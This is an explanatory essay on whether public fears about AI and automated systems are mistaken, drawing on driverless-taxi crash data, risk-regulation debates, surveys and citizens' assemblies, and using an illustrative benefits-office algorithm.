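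This record weakens the case for relying on the superforecasters' 0.38%, if they thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected AI to improve slowly. It doesn't show that the higher estimates are right, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting what people will do with it. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters who best predicted AI's capabilities have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on those too, for instance on whether governments force companies to slow down.

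### Where experts and the public disagree

For its 2025 report, Pew asked the American public and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions. The table shows the share who were extremely or very concerned about each harm.

| Harm | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78% | 65% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
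| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public were equally worried about biased decisions, one of the errors a caseworker is supposed to catch. They differed most over jobs, but the public was not always the more pessimistic group. In the same report, 62% of experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said his biggest worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own, which puts him closer to the experts on this point than to most other Americans.

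Many AI researchers share the public's concern about the pace of AI development. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

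The public seems to think extinction from AI is more likely than most researchers do. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Taken literally, "likely" means a probability far above the researchers' median of 5%, though some people who gave that answer may only mean they are worried. That probability is not far above the AI Futures Project's estimates, so whether the public is exaggerating the risk depends on which experts one compares it with.

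Experts therefore differ in which risks they can judge. A statistician who studies crashes can measure how often driverless taxis hurt people. An AI researcher may know better than anyone what the next model will do, but she has no special knowledge of labour markets and may depend on an AI company for her salary. People who are uneasy about riding in a driverless taxi on a mapped city street probably overrate that risk. They have also underrated how fast AI would improve, and may also have underrated some dangers of very capable systems. There is no measured risk of catastrophe to compare their fear with.

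### The cost of waiting for a safer system

Fear can also do harm by keeping a safer technology out of use. If human drivers cover 100 million miles that Waymo's cars could have driven, the company's figures imply about 377 injury crashes instead of 67. Nobody can identify the people hurt in the extra 310, because no record shows which crashes a driverless car would have avoided. People hurt by a driverless taxi can be identified, and their injuries may be reported on the news.

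This comparison assumes that the taxis replace human driving on similar streets. Some of their miles are extra, such as those they drive empty between passengers. But at these rates, a driverless fleet could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before the total number of injury crashes increased.

Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a financial interest in that conclusion, and it holds only if the early cars really are safer, which is hard to know before they have driven many miles. If a regulator required 300 million miles without a death before allowing any service, the cars could never drive enough to meet the requirement. Letting a small fleet grow as its safety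 record improves produces the evidence while limiting the harm if the cars turn out to be dangerous.

The argument for moving early is weaker when a mistake can't be undone. A city can take driverless taxis off its streets after a bad month. A country that delays a powerful AI system can change its mind a year later, although patients may have gone without a useful drug in the meantime. But even a fairly small chance of permanently losing control over AI may justify waiting.

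Suppose a benefits office's caseworkers wrongly stop 40 payments a year and an algorithm would wrongly stop 20. If the office keeps the caseworkers only because claimants fear the algorithm, 20 more people a year lose money they are entitled to.

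## Can policy correct mistaken judgements of risk?

If claimants fear an algorithm that would make fewer mistakes than caseworkers, the benefits office could try to change their minds instead of leaving decisions to caseworkers. That assumes the fear is mistaken, and legal scholars and psychologists have argued since the 1990s about when officials may assume this.

### The case for leaving risk to experts

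Breyer (1995) argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, first published in 1993, that public fear makes governments spend money in the wrong places. Zubler's (1994) review repeats several of the book's examples. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million went on raising the number of days a year that children could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245, although the site was a swamp where no children ate soil. A federal rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion for each life saved.

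Breyer described a vicious circle in which people misjudge a risk and Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws. The science is too uncertain to settle what is safe, so the agencies' decisions look arbitrary, which frightens people further. He doubted that better communication could break the circle. He wanted a small group of civil servants, with experience in several agencies and protection from political pressure, to set priorities for the whole government.

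Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made a similar proposal in *Laws of Fear* (2005), drawing on psychological research into how people focus on vivid examples and neglect probabilities. In *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006), he stresses that people sometimes fear what is nearly harmless and sometimes ignore serious dangers. The best argument for this position is that misdirected spending also harms people. Money spent cleaning up soil that nobody eats cannot pay for fire-resistant aircraft seats, and the passengers who die never learn that it could have saved them.

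Joseph Biden, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist". Zubler accepts the economics but thinks Breyer underestimates ordinary people. Breyer wrote that someone reading a drug label wants to know what to do, not how likely the drug is to harm him. Zubler replies that patients have different aims and attitudes to risk, so one instruction won't suit them all. He also cites evidence that workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately. Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, questions the quantitative risk assessment that Breyer's experts would rely on.

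### What a count of deaths leaves out

In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic writes that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". Accidents injure people whatever they believe, but to measure risk someone has to decide which injuries to count and what to divide them by. In Slovic's example, American coal mining between 1950 and 1970 became safer in deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous in deaths per miner, so a mine owner and a union could each cite a correct figure to support opposite conclusions.

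A benefits office has the same choice. If it stops twice as many payments, it may make fewer mistakes per pound of fraud prevented while more honest claimants lose their rent money. Some deaths are also more objectionable than others, even when the numbers are equal. Ten skiers who die on a slope chose to be there, unlike ten people poisoned by a factory whose profits go to someone else. A person can object more to the poisonings without having miscounted, because she cares about consent and fairness, which a death toll doesn't measure.

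This is a strong reason not to let experts settle every question about risk, but some beliefs can still be corrected. If a claimant thinks the algorithm wrongly stops 100 payments in every 1,000 and the true number is 8, she is mistaken about the number, whatever her view of consent.

### Reading evidence through group loyalty

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people's values affect what they believe the facts are. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticise Sunstein for treating public fears mainly as errors of reasoning. They argue that people tend to accept evidence that fits the way of life their group admires and to reject evidence that threatens it. A Cultural Cognition Project (2016) workshop note traces Kahan's later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy*, to this dispute.

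In that experiment, participants saw a table of results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users got better, but the proportion was lower, at 75% compared with 84%. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same kind of table labelled as data on gun control and crime. Among those best with numbers, people whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics didn't. Among those worse with numbers, the gap was 25 points. Attempts to repeat the finding that skill widens the gap have had mixed results, so it is safer to conclude that skill doesn't remove the bias.

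Sunstein replied that group loyalty is one of the ways people reason badly, since it works partly through social influence. He argued that a democracy should respect citizens' values without adopting their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's. Kahan had nevertheless offered what he thought might be the best defence of Sunstein on the blog Balkinization (2005), which was that talk of costs and benefits may let people with opposed values agree on a rule without fighting over whose way of life it endorses.

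The benefits office can apply Sunstein's distinction. The number of payments the algorithm wrongly stops is a factual question, but claimants and voters should have as much say as statisticians in deciding how much a wrongful stop matters. Kahan's evidence suggests that the office will struggle to correct mistaken beliefs about the facts if a political party has made the algorithm a symbol of something else. That may not have happened yet with wrongly stopped housing payments.

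### Do plain numbers change minds?

Risks are easier to understand as counts than as percentages. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 90% of those and 5% of honest claims. Few people can say how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent. In counts, 10 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 9 of them along with about 50 honest ones. So 9 of the 59 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 15%. When Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians medical problems of this kind in 1998, the physicians reasoned correctly 46% of the time with counts and 10% with percentages.

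Counts can also frighten people. In 2000 Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% of clinicians refused. When told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The risk is the same, but the count may have made clinicians picture the 20 violent patients. An office that wants to inform people should therefore state both halves of a count, such as 8 payments wrongly stopped and 992 claims without that mistake.

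Comparisons with familiar risks are harder to get right. A 1988 manual for chemical plant managers suggested 14 comparisons and ranked them by how well the public would receive them. Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the comparisons in 1990 and found no correlation between the manual's ranking and people's ratings. A claimant may also resent hearing that she is more likely to lose a letter in the post than to lose her payment because of the algorithm, since the office chose the algorithm and saves money by using it. The caseworkers' error rate is a better comparison because it bears on the choice the office has to make.

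Publishing an algorithm's accuracy can shift people's opinion of it, though perhaps not by much. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 370 people used an AI's scores to help them judge whether others were lying. Participants in the high-accuracy condition were about a third of a standard deviation less inclined to think the AI worse than the average person (99% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.58). Changing people's beliefs may not change their choices, since algorithm aversion can persist even when it costs people money, according to the research reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

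### A notice for claimants

A guide to risk communication from the National Academies recommends working out what people need to know in their particular situation. Colorado's working group, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), recommended telling people in plain language what role an AI system played in a decision. A claimant would also need to know how often the system is wrong and whether the alternative is any better. An office could publish a notice like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

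| For every 1,000 claims | Honest claims wrongly stopped | Fraudulent claims wrongly paid | All wrongful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Algorithm alone | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Algorithm, with a caseworker deciding | 6 | 18 | 24 |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

In this example, the caseworker makes the algorithm's decisions less accurate overall but protects honest claimants. The third arrangement does the least harm if a wrongful stop is more than three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Because the office publishes both kinds of error, people who disagree about that ratio can reach their own conclusions. The office could truthfully claim in a press release that the third arrangement "halves wrongful stops" compared with caseworkers alone, but the notice shows that this means 6 fewer per 1,000 claims.

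The office needs to explain in the notice how it got its figures. If an auditor established the truth about a separate random sample of 10,000 claims for each arrangement, the difference between 8 and 6 would have a margin of error of about 2.3 either way, so it could be due to chance. The difference between 12 and 6 would be clear. The auditor would have to investigate unflagged claims as well as flagged ones.

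An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the algorithm is wrong far more often. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claimants have protected addresses, and they suffer 4 of the algorithm's 8 wrongful stops. One in five of them would wrongly lose a payment, compared with one in 245 other claimants. The office should report the rate for such a group separately, because those claimants have good reason to be afraid.

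### Incident reports and independent statistics

A notice covers the errors an agency has looked for. Mandatory incident reports can reveal harms the agency didn't expect or would prefer not to publish. Californians seem to want this kind of openness. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that holding companies accountable for harm was among the themes with the strongest support when the state consulted residents about AI that year. One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box". California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, which must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

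A count of incidents can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is unless it comes with the amount of use. Waymo's crash reports, for example, would mean little without its mileage. Better reporting can also make an improving system look worse. If the actual number of wrongful stops at an office falls from 40 to 35 a year while the share it detects rises from a quarter to four-fifths, the number it reports will rise from 10 to 28. Anyone who publishes such figures should therefore also publish how much effort the agency put into finding incidents.

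Evidence from outside AI suggests that publishing safety records can change behaviour. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores then rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the admissions in 2019 and found no convincing effect, because an earlier salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison. Benefit claimants also can't switch offices the way diners can switch restaurants, so published errors help them mainly if a court, a legislature or the press then pressures the agency.

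It also matters who publishes. A survey of 734 people in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 57% of respondents in French-speaking Switzerland had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. Officials often attribute public disbelief to a loss of trust, but *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts* (1997) argues that this is nearly a tautology, since not believing someone is much the same as not trusting them. An office would learn more by asking what made claimants stop believing it.

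### What happens when citizens study AI

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give ordinary people time, briefing materials and access to experts. A deliberative poll also surveys them before and after, which shows whether information changes their views.

The largest such exercise on AI chatbots took place over a weekend in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on 1,545 participants in four countries. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose everywhere:

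| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants became more critical of chatbots on some questions and less critical on others. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. In all four countries, fewer people agreed that chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically. The figures above compare participants only with their own earlier answers, not with the control group of 1,108 people. Meta, which makes AI products, ran the forum with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, although an outside committee vetted the briefing materials.

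Members of a Belgian panel changed their minds more. Over three weekends in 2024, 60 residents tried out AI applications, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. The report on the Missions Publiques website gives their average agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

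The panel had no control group, and its organisers warn against generalising from it. It also began with demonstrations of 15 applications, which may have made participants feel positive about AI. Yet they wrote that AI threatened many professions, and they wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as high risk instead of low risk. They also made "human in the loop and human contact" one of their nine key messages.

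The 40 members of the Swiss assembly took a similar view after four days of study in November 2025. They rejected AI making decisions in their place and summed up their position as "AI, good servant, bad master". The wish for a person to decide therefore doesn't seem to come just from ignorance. However, people who give up several days to discuss AI may differ from those who don't. Only about a tenth of the Swiss residents invited to the survey answered it, and a quarter of those who answered volunteered for the assembly.

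People in a group may also persuade each other with bad arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the support people voiced for a proposal predicted how their group's opinion shifted, more strongly so when the speakers justified it well. This offers some reassurance that reasons mattered as well as social pressure.

Most of these exercises are only advisory. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and governments could set the pace of development. Slovic's study of citizens who could close a nuclear plant suggests that giving people real power might also do more for trust than giving them information. But the assembly would still face experts who disagree about catastrophe, and it couldn't determine by voting whose estimate is right.

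### Trials, and the harm done by waiting

People may also change their minds about a policy after living with it. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre during a seven-month trial in 2006 and then held a referendum. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher, reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014) that traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. Fewer than four in ten residents had supported the charge beforehand, but 53% voted to keep it. Some may have responded to the evidence and others may just have got used to paying. A trial that widens in stages, like the schedule for acne prescriptions, would also limit the harm if the fears proved right.

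Waiting for evidence also has a downside. *Risk-risk analysis* compares the harm a measure prevents with the harm it causes. Breyer gives the example of sewage disposal rules that were intended to save one life every five years. The rules would have encouraged cities to burn the waste, causing two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved.

The same method can compare testing an algorithm with adopting it at once. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a month. Its caseworkers wrongly stop 12 payments a month and the algorithm would wrongly stop 8, unless it has a hidden fault, in which case it would wrongly stop 40. A three-month test would reveal the fault, and the office would then keep its caseworkers. The expected numbers of wrongful stops over the first year are:

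| Chance of a hidden fault | Never adopt | Test for three months | Adopt at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 144 | 115 | 173 |
| 2% | 144 | 109 | 104 |

The test prevents far more harm than the delay causes if the chance of a fault is one in five, but slightly less if it is one in fifty. The table assumes that an office that adopts at once never notices the fault during the year. If the office monitored its decisions closely enough to find the fault after one month and then went back to its caseworkers, adopting at once would lead to about 111 wrongful stops even in the first row, fewer than testing would.

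Risk-risk analysis can be abused, because whoever does it chooses which harms to include. An agency might count the errors that caseworkers make during a delay and leave out the claimants who stop applying because they fear the algorithm. The method also needs probabilities, so it is little help in assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe, where experts' estimates differ widely.

### When people are too calm

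Correcting people's judgement of a risk sometimes means alarming them. Radon, a radioactive gas found in homes, for example, worries experts more than the public. With AI, people may not know there is a risk to judge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them and their rights. For example, a claimant who thinks a person chose to investigate her has no reason to ask whether an algorithm misread her empty address field.

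Warnings work better when they make it easy to act. In a 1998 experiment by Neil Weinstein and colleagues, some homeowners who already planned to test for radon watched a video that stressed the danger. About 10% of them then ordered a test, compared with 8% of those who saw no such warning. About a third of those who instead received simple instructions and an order form did so. A letter that stops a payment should therefore say that an algorithm flagged the claim, list the facts it used and enclose an appeal form.

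### Does a human final decision answer the fear?

People say that human approval would make them more willing to accept AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum of 503 people in the United States and India, held with companies including Meta and Microsoft. Participants were cautious about letting AI agents act for them in medicine or finance, but were open to it with safeguards such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. That safeguard leaves the decision with the person who will bear the consequences, whereas a caseworker's approval leaves it with an employee of the agency.

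That approval does little for a claimant who distrusts the agency, though a caseworker who talks to her can ease the fear that nobody will listen. If the claimant fears a mistake, providing a caseworker properly addresses that fear only if the office can show that caseworkers reduce such mistakes.

Suppose the reviewers confirm every recommendation, so the algorithm still wrongly stops 8 payments per 1,000. A claimant who had guessed 10 lowers her guess to 2 when she learns that a person checks each case, so her error grows from 2 to 6. Another claimant who lowers a guess of 30 to 10 gets closer to the truth, but only by believing in a check that doesn't happen. Both now have less reason to read the letter closely or appeal, and appeals are one of the few ways the office learns of its mistakes.

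An office could avoid this by calling the caseworker a safeguard against errors only when its published figures show that she is one. If a larger sample confirmed the difference, the office could truthfully say in the invented notice that, per 1,000 claims, caseworkers prevent 2 wrongful stops and let through 6 more fraudulent claims.

### Who gains from calling fear irrational?

Slovic argues that defining risk is an exercise of power, because the definition largely determines which policy looks best. An agency that calls its claimants irrational can dismiss their complaints without investigating them, and a company can present a demand for testing as superstition. Experts who want more authority over regulation also benefit if the public seems unfit to have any. Sunstein's mechanisms may still be real, since a claim that serves someone's interests can also be true.

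Other people gain from fear. A taxi firm can use it to keep out driverless rivals, a campaign group can raise money from it, and an AI company can advertise the power of its models by warning about them. So a speaker's interests don't show whether a fear is exaggerated. A better test is whether they publish what outsiders would need to prove them wrong. A benefits office that has never measured how often its algorithm wrongly stops a payment can't know that its claimants are too afraid.
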